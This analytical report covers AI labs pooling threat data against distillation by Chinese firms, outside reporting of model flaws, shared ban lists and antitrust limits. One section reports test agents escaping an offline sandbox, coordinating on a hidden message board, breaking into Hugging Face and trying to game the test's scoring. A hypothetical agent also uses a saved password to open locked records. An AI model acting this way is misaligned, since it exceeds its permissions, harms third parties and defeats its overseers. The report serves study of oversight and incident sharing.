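In a memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", which hid where the requests came from, The News reports. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically.

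Anthropic made the most detailed accusation on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total, but that was still nearly three times the number of examples used to train Alpaca.

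Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers went through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the resellers replaced it. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, but some groups of accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

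None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the accusers' account. Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it used, such as request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but did not publish the data.

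In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. At least one detail in their advisory is wrong. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025, among the models copied. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China responded to the growing pressure by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

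### What the labs did together

Some pooling had begun by February. Anthropic wrote that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic work out who was behind a campaign. This is the most concrete benefit of pooling against model copying that any lab has published, but Anthropic did not write that its partners' information had also helped it stop anyone sooner.

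Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three labs were sharing information through the FMF to detect copying. The report relied on unnamed sources. According to Claw Times, OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment on the record.

Two later accounts seem to contradict Bloomberg's. Meserole, the FMF's director, told a House hearing on 4 June that antitrust law had made the FMF cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and added, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Later that summer, Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* went further, stating that US companies "are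 not collaborating with each other to stop" the copying.

Hendrix warns that the transcript may contain small errors, but it probably records this remark correctly. Meserole repeated the point when the subcommittee's chairman asked him about antitrust, and Just Security quotes him in almost the same words. The committee's own summary of the hearing omits both remarks.

The accounts fit together once the levels of cooperation are separated:

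| Kind of cooperation | Evidence by summer 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Exchanging signs of copying | Anthropic described it in February, Bloomberg reported it in April and OpenAI confirmed its own part |
| Discussing how to identify copying | Took place in the FMF, cautiously, by Meserole's account |
| Discussing how to counter copying | Had not happened in the FMF by 4 June |
| Acting together, for example by closing the same accounts | No lab had announced any |

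The labs were sharing threat signals but were not yet taking joint countermeasures. Meserole spoke only for the FMF, so two labs could have discussed countermeasures privately. Just Security's broader statement is true of joint action, but the same article acknowledges that the FMF has helped its members share information. Its authors had helped to develop a bill that would give antitrust protection to efforts against distillation, so they had a reason to emphasise what was missing.

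Each lab could still act alone, sometimes in ways that helped the others. Sandra Joyce of Google told the same hearing that in January her company had taken down IPIDEA, a network that routed internet traffic through other people's connections. She said more than 500 threat actors had been using it for distillation and to hide their locations. Google didn't need its rivals' agreement, and anyone who had used the network to copy Claude or GPT also lost access to it.

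The Just Security article also describes a countermeasure that requires labs to cooperate. A lab can slow copying by releasing a new model only to trusted customers at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But if three labs have models of similar ability and one sells its model to everyone, copiers can copy that one instead. The restriction works only if all three agree to it, which would make it a coordinated delay.

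### Whether copying slowed after April

Anthropic's published counts give no sign of a fall:

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | More than 16 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |

The first Alibaba figure comes from a letter Anthropic sent to US lawmakers, which *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes. The second comes from a September news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. But even if the larger figure includes all 28.8 million exchanges in the smaller one, at least 122 million took place after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the earlier period.

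The evidence also covers other labs' models and other copiers. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (short pieces of text that models process) from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so Moonshot's copying happened at least two months after Bloomberg's report.

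None of this proves that pooling failed. A lab that gets better at detection will count more copying even if the true amount stays the same, and Anthropic may have found Alibaba's accounts partly because of what other labs told it. Without the sharing, the totals might have been higher. The counts also don't show how much a copier collected before losing access. A better measure, which no lab has published, would be the average number of exchanges that a fraudulent account completes before a lab closes it, with separate figures for accounts that another lab had warned about.

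Pooled detection is more likely to raise the cost of copying than to end it. In the February case, if shared warnings had let Anthropic close accounts after half as many exchanges, the copiers would have needed about 48,000 accounts instead of 24,000 to collect the same number of exchanges. Whether that would have stopped them depends on what an account costs. Uren, drawing on a profile of China's grey market, reports that users there pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price for access to Claude. Resellers keep prices down by collecting free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several people, and sometimes secretly substituting a cheaper model. If labs were making fraudulent accounts scarce, the grey-market price should rise, but in July it was still very low.

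Resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations to companies that train models, and pooled detection can do little to stop this. For example, a student buys cheap access and asks Claude for help with an essay, and the reseller sells the exchange to an AI developer. Because the student really wanted help, the exchange doesn't contain the repetitive prompts by which labs recognise distillation. Martindale calls direct attacks fairly simple to stop by comparison. Labs can still look for the reseller's accounts, but Uren describes agents who travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass identity checks in person.

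He concluded that efforts to disrupt this market would have limited effect. He thought penalties aimed at particular companies were more promising, but doubted that Washington would risk its relations with Beijing. Reuters had reported in June that the US government dropped a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist. Labs can supply the evidence for such penalties but can't impose them.

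Sharing suspicions can also harm innocent users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every method on its list has harmless uses. A university researcher may ask a model to grade thousands of answers and explain each mark, which looks much like copying. The three US agencies advise labs to "subtly alter" answers to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful for training, and Google already has defences that can make a student model worse. As with shared bans, one lab's mistake could spread to the others, but a researcher who gets poorer answers may never notice.

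### What has happened to the American lead

If copying helps Chinese developers catch up, the gap between their models and American ones should be shrinking, and it appears to be. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes Meserole's estimate that similar capabilities used to appear abroad 12 to 18 months after a US release, and now appear after about four to six months. That lead is still substantial because models improve quickly. At the doubling rate METR found, a lead of four to six months means US models can complete tasks two to three times as long as rival models can, compared with eight times as long for a 12-month lead.

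The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a narrower estimate that compared closed-weight and open-weight models only on hacking ability. According to Just Security, the institute put the gap at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. These ranges overlap, so the true change could be small. The institute also measured something different from Meserole, since not every open-weight model is Chinese.

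Neither estimate shows how much of the change is due to copying. Meserole told Congress only that he didn't think the shrinking lead and the growth of distillation were "unrelated". Chinese labs also have skilled engineers, published research and chips of their own, and would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat without Claude's answers. The US agencies called distillation the "core" of the six companies' strategy, but they inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

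The estimates also can't show whether the April sharing worked. A model released in June may have learned from answers its developer collected the previous winter, so any benefit from better detection in April would take months to show up in the gap.

### Safety or commercial protection

Labs have a financial reason to stop others from copying their models, and critics can fairly ask whether the safety argument is just a more respectable way to present that interest. US officials estimate that American labs lose billions of dollars a year in revenue to copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Google's own report calls distillation attacks intellectual property theft and says they don't usually endanger ordinary users, because the risk falls mainly on the companies that develop and sell models. AI companies trained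 their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the talk of theft "a somewhat loaded position".

The labs' terms of service also go further than safety requires. They forbid competitors from training on the answers of the labs' models, even if those competitors would add equally strong safeguards and never publish the weights.

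But copying can also spread dangerous abilities without the protections that came with them. Meserole argued in his written testimony that once a developer openly releases a distilled model, malicious actors of all kinds can use its abilities without worrying about safeguards. ASIS International reports that the White House made a similar argument in an April memo and also complained of harm to the US market. Anthropic raised both concerns in its letter about Alibaba, warning that the copying would give Chinese companies advanced hacking capabilities sooner and that it turned hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for competitors.

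Both motives are real, and how much the safety argument matters depends on what the copier takes. The NSA, CISA and FBI list software engineering among the skills that Alibaba copied. A model that writes code well can probably also help someone break into a computer, so there is good reason to worry if it has weak safeguards and anyone can download it. The agencies also list customer service conversations and the creation of images and characters. Copying those may well be unfair to the company that paid to develop them, but it is hard to see how it endangers the public.

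The commercial motive also limits what this case can show about cooperation on other risks. Copying costs each lab money, so each has a selfish reason to warn the others and to act on their warnings. Even so, four months after the February disclosures, the FMF's members had not discussed a joint response to copying. A lab gains less from warning its rivals about a danger mostly to the public, such as a user who seems to be trying to make a biological weapon.

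## What customers and other outsiders can add

A lab's logs record what its model did, but often not whether the model acted correctly. Deployers can often tell, because they run models on their own records and payment systems. They can also notice failures that no developer's tests cover. Many use models from several labs, so they may be the only people who know that two labs' models fail in the same way.

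Suppose an agent makes a particular mistake, such as paying $4,000 on a $400 invoice, once in every 50,000 tasks. A lab that tries 10,000 tasks before release has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing the mistake. A bank that runs 20,000 tasks a day will see it about twice in a working week. After release, the mistake will also appear in the lab's logs, because the lab handles far more traffic than any one bank. But a $4,000 payment looks normal there, and only the bank knows how much the invoice was for.

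Labs, customers and researchers have all argued for using outsiders' knowledge, though for different purposes. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, it wrote that "no one organization can solve these cybersecurity problems alone". A bank quoted in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* said of a new monitoring system, "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them." After the July break-in at Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement published by OpenAI (2026) that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that "the entire industry" had to prepare for more such incidents.

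Anthropic was mainly asking for help with flaws in ordinary software, the bank wanted control of its data, and Delangue wanted broad access to AI, which would also benefit his company. Researchers argue more generally that anyone who finds a flaw in one model should be able to tell every developer whose model may share it.

### A bank with two suppliers

Suppose a bank uses Lab A's model to match payments with invoices and keeps Lab B's as a backup. When a record is locked, either model should ask a clerk to open it. Sometimes the model instead finds an employee's saved password in a shared folder and opens the record itself. In one month this happens six times with Lab A's model and four times with Lab B's.

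The bank opens a support ticket with each lab. Lab A's engineers see six odd cases at a single customer and may well blame the bank's instructions to the agent. Lab B's engineers see four and could do the same. Only the bank knows that both models use the password, but the bank can't be sure why. The models may share a weakness, or something in the bank's set-up, such as an instruction to clear every record by 5 p.m., may lead any model to use the password. The bank can remove the instruction and run the same tasks again. If both agents still use the password, other companies' agents probably do too.

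Those companies may never hear about it:

| Who could use the warning | How the news could reach them |
| --- | --- |
| Labs A and B | The bank's two support tickets |
| Lab C, whose model may behave the same way | Lab A or Lab B passes it on, or the bank publishes it |
| Other banks | The bank reports it to the banking industry's ISAC |
| A hospital that uses Lab A's model | Lab A decides to warn its customers |

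The bank can't send the report through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose channel isn't open to customers.

### One report for every affected developer

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to close this gap. People who find flaws would use a standard report, which would make each flaw easier to reproduce and rank. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect. The bank would write one report, and Lab C would receive it along with Labs A and B.

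Ordinary software has had something similar for decades. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps people who find a flaw in several companies' products contact all of those companies before the flaw becomes public. When many products contain the same faulty component, one repair often works for all of them, but two AI models that share a weakness have no common component to repair. Each lab has to change its own training or filters and check that the change hasn't broken something else. Some labs will finish long before others, and until the last one does, every recipient has a description of a weakness that can still be exploited somewhere. This is a good reason to send the most dangerous findings to fewer people.

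Government testers already do part of this work. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can recognise a weakness that turns up at both. OpenAI describes UK AISI's tests of its protections against biological misuse as ongoing rather than tied to a single launch. Anthropic writes that the two institutes' work has "materially improved" the security of its systems. These testers are expert and trusted, but they don't use the systems for everyday business tasks, such as processing a bank's invoices, as customers do.

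### Early access for selected organisations

The labs' best-known programmes for outsiders give selected organisations early access to a powerful model. Anthropic started one of these, Project Glasswing, in April 2026 with about 50 partners. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits for Claude Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It chose those whose software would be most dangerous to leave open to attack. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

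Partners scan their own code, compare methods with one another and report results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found in about the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by 22 May. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real flaws and 62.4 per cent as serious.

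Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic had already answered the first complaint by pointing out that most of the flaws were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow before publication. The second complaint has persisted, because when the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger after five months, it found many discrepancies, and the published data still covered only a small fraction of the findings.

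OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, gives vetted security practitioners access to advanced models for defensive work. Meserole described its aims to Congress but gave no figures for participants or results.

Glasswing is good evidence that outsiders can do work a lab can't do alone, because Cloudflare's engineers know Cloudflare's systems. It is weaker evidence for shared customer input about AI models, because the published totals count flaws Claude found in other people's software, not faults partners found in Claude. Each programme also belongs to one lab, so a partner that noticed a fault would naturally report it to that lab.

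### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran each agent in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found flaws in a server that supplied them with software, and used the server to get online and leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

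OpenAI first said that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. He and two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 7 and 13 July.

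OpenAI is therefore the main source for earlier events, and its technical report openly describes several missed warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the software server. The responders took the server offline, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the server's maker the next day. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day or so.

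Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring. The company knew an AI agent had carried out the attack but not whose model it was.

| July 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is safe |
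| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its test agents |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and connect the incidents |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 | Anthropic starts to review its own hacking tests |

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the name of an OpenAI server.

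The public announcement prompted Anthropic to check for the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By the second day, the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The cause was different. An outside testing company, Irregular, had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

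Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also got online from Irregular's tests and had broken into a real website. OpenAI (2026) describes that case and a warning the company received from UK AISI on 3 August. UK AISI had found 19 events in which agents exceeded the limits of a test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another lab's. Irregular and UK AISI could see a pattern across companies because they tested several companies' models.

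Companies sharing a channel with Hugging Face could probably have identified the culprit sooner, because OpenAI would have recognised its own server's name at once. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July, when the two companies were already in touch, OpenAI could have stopped its tests then. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have prevented an incident on 19 July, when agents in another test used material left over from the earlier activity to gain control of some of OpenAI's own systems.

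Earlier sharing between labs might have helped more. If OpenAI had warned its rivals in late May, Anthropic could have started its review eight weeks sooner. But OpenAI writes that in early July its incident-response leaders still didn't grasp the significance of the message board. A channel between labs would not have solved that, because OpenAI couldn't pass on a warning its own leaders hadn't understood. The law might not have required disclosure either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work.

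### Why customers may not report

A bank that reports an agent's misuse of passwords also admits that it left a password in a shared folder, which would draw scrutiny from its regulator, its clients and their lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the same fear among developers, writing that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

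A reporting scheme like the one for American pilots could partly solve this problem. Pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. An AI scheme could likewise hide the bank's name from other labs. It would work less well for a very large customer, because a detailed account of an unusual payment system might identify its owner.

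Confidentiality can also stop a lab from seeing evidence of misuse. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that its monitoring could connect suspicious activity across sessions and accounts. Banks, law firms and others bound by strict rules found this hard to accept. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that on 1 September the company announced a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated system still looks for serious misuse but sends alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

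The customer's staff may well judge an alert better than Anthropic's staff, since they know what their colleagues are working on. But Anthropic may then learn the details only if the customer shares them. An attacker with stolen passwords from three companies could split a job across those companies' accounts, just as attackers can split one between labs. Anthropic describes connecting activity across sessions and accounts, but doesn't say whether its system can compare activity between customers.

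Those who do report can create a different problem by sending too many reports. Anthropic writes that open-source maintainers already face a flood of poor bug reports written by AI, and that some asked it to send even its checked findings more slowly. Suppose a central office for AI flaws receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 50 are real, and each takes two hours to check. The office needs about 12 full-time staff, and checking takes 40 hours for every real flaw. It could accept only failures that the sender can reproduce. If that rule removes 800 false reports and 10 real ones, checking takes 9.5 hours per real flaw. But the 10 real reports it loses are likely to include mistakes that happen once in 50,000 tasks, which customers are better placed to find than anyone else.

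### Customers and the public want different things

Customers are much more likely to report a filter that refuses a legitimate request than one that lets a harmful request through, because the person who made the harmful request is usually pleased to get an answer. A lab that relied on customer feedback would therefore hear mostly about refusals and would tend to loosen its safeguards.

Such complaints can still be justified. While investigating the break-in, Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its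 own computers. It also complained to the providers, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber. The complaint was useful because it described a failure that probably affects several labs and that an ordinary safety test that counts only harmful answers would have missed.

Which customers a lab consults also matters. More than 100 customers helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* calls them "a self-selected group of large buyers". They asked for control over their data and got it, but none of them was responsible for representing people whom a bank's AI agent might wrongly refuse a loan.

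Sometimes the customer gains from the harm. A marketing firm whose agent writes fake reviews has no reason to report it, and the restaurant that loses business doesn't know which model wrote them. At least two of the organisations that Claude broke into didn't even know that anything had happened. Outsiders like these need a place to send evidence when they can't name the lab, and they need labs to look for victims. When UK AISI's own tests went wrong, for example, it told GitHub, the software platform its agents had misused, and worked with it to notify the affected users.

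### Shared lists of banned users

A lab that bans an attacker could also share the person's identity with other labs. The FMF's agreement allows members to share information about "potential threat actors", but the labs have not announced a common list of banned users. Such a list would stop some attackers from moving to another provider, but if one lab banned someone by mistake, all the others could do the same.

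The rule for using the list matters a lot. Suppose a million people have accounts at all five leading labs, and 1,000 of them are attackers. Suppose also that each lab catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000, and that the labs' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Attackers shut out of all five labs | Innocent users shut out of all five |
| --- | --- | --- |
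| Each lab bans only the users it has flagged itself | 590 | Almost none |
| One lab's flag leads to a ban everywhere | Almost all 1,000 | About 4,985 |
| Flags from two labs lead to a ban everywhere | Almost all 1,000 | About 10 |

The last rule's excellent result depends on the assumption that labs make mistakes independently. A security researcher who sends the same alarming prompts to every lab will alarm them all for the same reason. If each lab had a 50 per cent chance of flagging each such researcher, the two-lab rule would shut out 81 per cent of them. The rule would also miss attackers who use one lab at a time, whom a shared list is mainly meant to catch.

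Automatic shared bans could harm legitimate customers. In the middle of an emergency, Hugging Face sent real attack commands to commercial models, so its traffic looked just like an attacker's. The providers only blocked the requests, but a shared ban might have cut Hugging Face off from every participating lab while the investigation was still under way. Anthropic has also seen attackers use business customers' stolen passwords, so a list of account holders could contain the names of victims.

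American banks have long shared records of customers who misused accounts, through companies such as ChexSystems. Federal law lets people see and dispute their own records, and the company generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. Labs that shared a similar list of users would need to offer at least these protections, whatever privacy law requires. Each entry should include a reason and an expiry date. The lab that adds an entry should tell the person, unless that would ruin an investigation, and should send any correction to every lab that received the name.

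## Whether antitrust law is the real obstacle

Labs that agree to ban the same users could also end up in court, because competitors who jointly refuse to serve someone may break antitrust law. Labs and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) often cite antitrust law as a reason for not cooperating more. It is a serious obstacle to coordinated delay but a much smaller one to sharing threat signals. The dispute over sharing is mostly about whether fear of the law has stopped exchanges that a court would have allowed.

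### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides alone to delay a model doesn't violate Section 1, even if rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because similar behaviour alone doesn't suggest an agreement. But companies can make an illegal agreement without signing anything, and a court can infer one from emails, meetings, or conduct that would make little sense without an agreement.

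If an agreement is illegal per se, as agreements to restrict output usually are, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that it harmed competition, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to good results. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can then show a benefit to competition, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

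The Justice Department can prosecute the worst antitrust violations as crimes. The department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can also bring civil cases. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits and can win three times what they lost. Suppose four labs illegally delay their models for six months, and a court finds that this cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month. The loss is $120 million, so the damages are $360 million, and the subscribers can collect the whole sum from any one of the four labs.

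### Why safety is a weak defence

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that engineers competing on price would cut corners and endanger the public with unsafe structures. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the Society without deciding whether the danger was real, because Congress had already determined, in passing the Sherman Act, that competition serves the public. Companies therefore can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

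The argument for a coordinated delay is uncomfortably similar. Labs say competition pushes each of them to shorten testing, and that an agreement to slow down would make everyone safer. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll thought the 1978 decision arguably stops courts from weighing competitive harm against other kinds of benefit. They also worried that if safety could excuse such harm, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses.

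Labs might argue that safety benefits competition, since customers may buy more from an industry they trust. They could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to college football because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules. Felstead thinks labs that let an independent auditor decide when to pause could make a similar argument. The comparison is weak, though, because labs already sell models without an agreement to pause. A judge might still be reluctant to punish companies for trying to prevent a catastrophe, but a lab can't know that in advance.

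### The four levels in court

Suppose Lab A finds a prompt that gets its model to write malware, and emails it to Lab B, which fixes the same weakness in its own model. This exchange is very probably lawful. The labs haven't agreed on prices, output or customers, and a plaintiff would struggle even at the first step of the rule of reason, because repairing a flaw doesn't make a product scarcer or more expensive. The exchange becomes riskier if Lab A also says it will delay its next model until October and Lab B then delays its own, because the email could be evidence of an agreement on release dates.

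Common tests are also fairly safe if they give customers more information. Five labs that wrote a test of whether models help people make biological weapons, and published their scores, would probably face little antitrust risk. But if they also persuaded cloud companies to reject any model without a certificate that costs $10 million, a start-up that couldn't afford one would have good reason to sue. Something similar happened in 1980, when makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the country's largest producer of steel conduit.

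Joint countermeasures are harder to defend. If three labs agree to close every account belonging to a reseller they suspect of distillation, the reseller can call it a group boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying group's expulsion of a member as illegal per se, because nobody had shown that the group had market power or controlled something its rivals needed. The three leading labs might well have such power. They would be much safer sharing the evidence and letting each lab decide what to do. A reseller with 20,000 fraudulent accounts probably wouldn't sue, because it would have to open its records to the labs' lawyers, but an American start-up that the labs had wrongly suspected would be more likely to.

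Labs that agree to delay a release can face antitrust risk even when the government wants more time. Just Security describes an executive order that asked developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Suppose three labs would each allow 90 days, but none wants to wait two extra months while its rivals are selling. If they agree that all three will wait, a court could treat the agreement as a restriction on output and refuse to consider what the longer review achieved. If a law required the 90 days, the labs could wait without any antitrust risk.

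### The case that legal doubt deters cooperation

Felstead concedes that genuine safety collaboration may not break the law, and thinks most of it would probably survive the rule of reason. But he argues that doubt about its legality can be enough to stop it. A lab may decide that the cost of an investigation and the damage to its reputation outweigh the benefit of working with a rival.

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC added to the doubt by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines, issued in 2000, explained how the agencies would assess joint projects and created "safety zones" for collaborations they would presume lawful, such as those whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of a market. According to Felstead, the agencies withdrew the guidelines because the document relied on outdated policy statements and no longer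 reflected how the law had developed. By the summer of 2026 the agencies had asked for comments on a replacement but hadn't issued any guidance on AI security.

The withdrawal probably matters less than this suggests. Felstead doubts that the market-share limit would have helped the leading labs. The labs' lawyers lost a useful description of how officials would reason, but probably not a safe harbour they could have used. Anthropic was also asking for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, so the old guidelines hadn't settled its doubts.

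A company can ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both often take months, which is too slow for a researcher with an urgent warning. But a lab could ask once about a standing arrangement instead of asking about every jailbreak. The security company CyberPoint did this, and in October 2014 the Justice Department cleared its platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The agencies can also move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about public health projects during the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

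The caution of company lawyers may be harder to change. Just Security quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would probably block significant communication between the labs' ordinary employees. This is plausible because a lawyer who approves an exchange that leads to a lawsuit will probably get the blame, while few people will hear about a warning that the lawyer stopped. Delay can have the same effect as refusal, for example if attackers use a new jailbreak for a week and legal review takes ten days.

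### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once raised the same fear about sharing information on ordinary cyber threats. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some companies hesitated because advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies responded with a policy statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement gave the two agencies' view of the law, so it couldn't stop a customer or a state from suing.

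Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act says that private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, defensive measures or related assistance for cybersecurity purposes. Just Security argues that the act made it far clearer what companies could legally do, though it acknowledges that the rules themselves may not have changed much.

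Clearer law doesn't guarantee more sharing. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the federal government's automated scheme had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large participant had stopped contributing. The 2015 law's protections remained in place throughout. Companies may have shared more among themselves in those years, so the fall doesn't show that the law failed.

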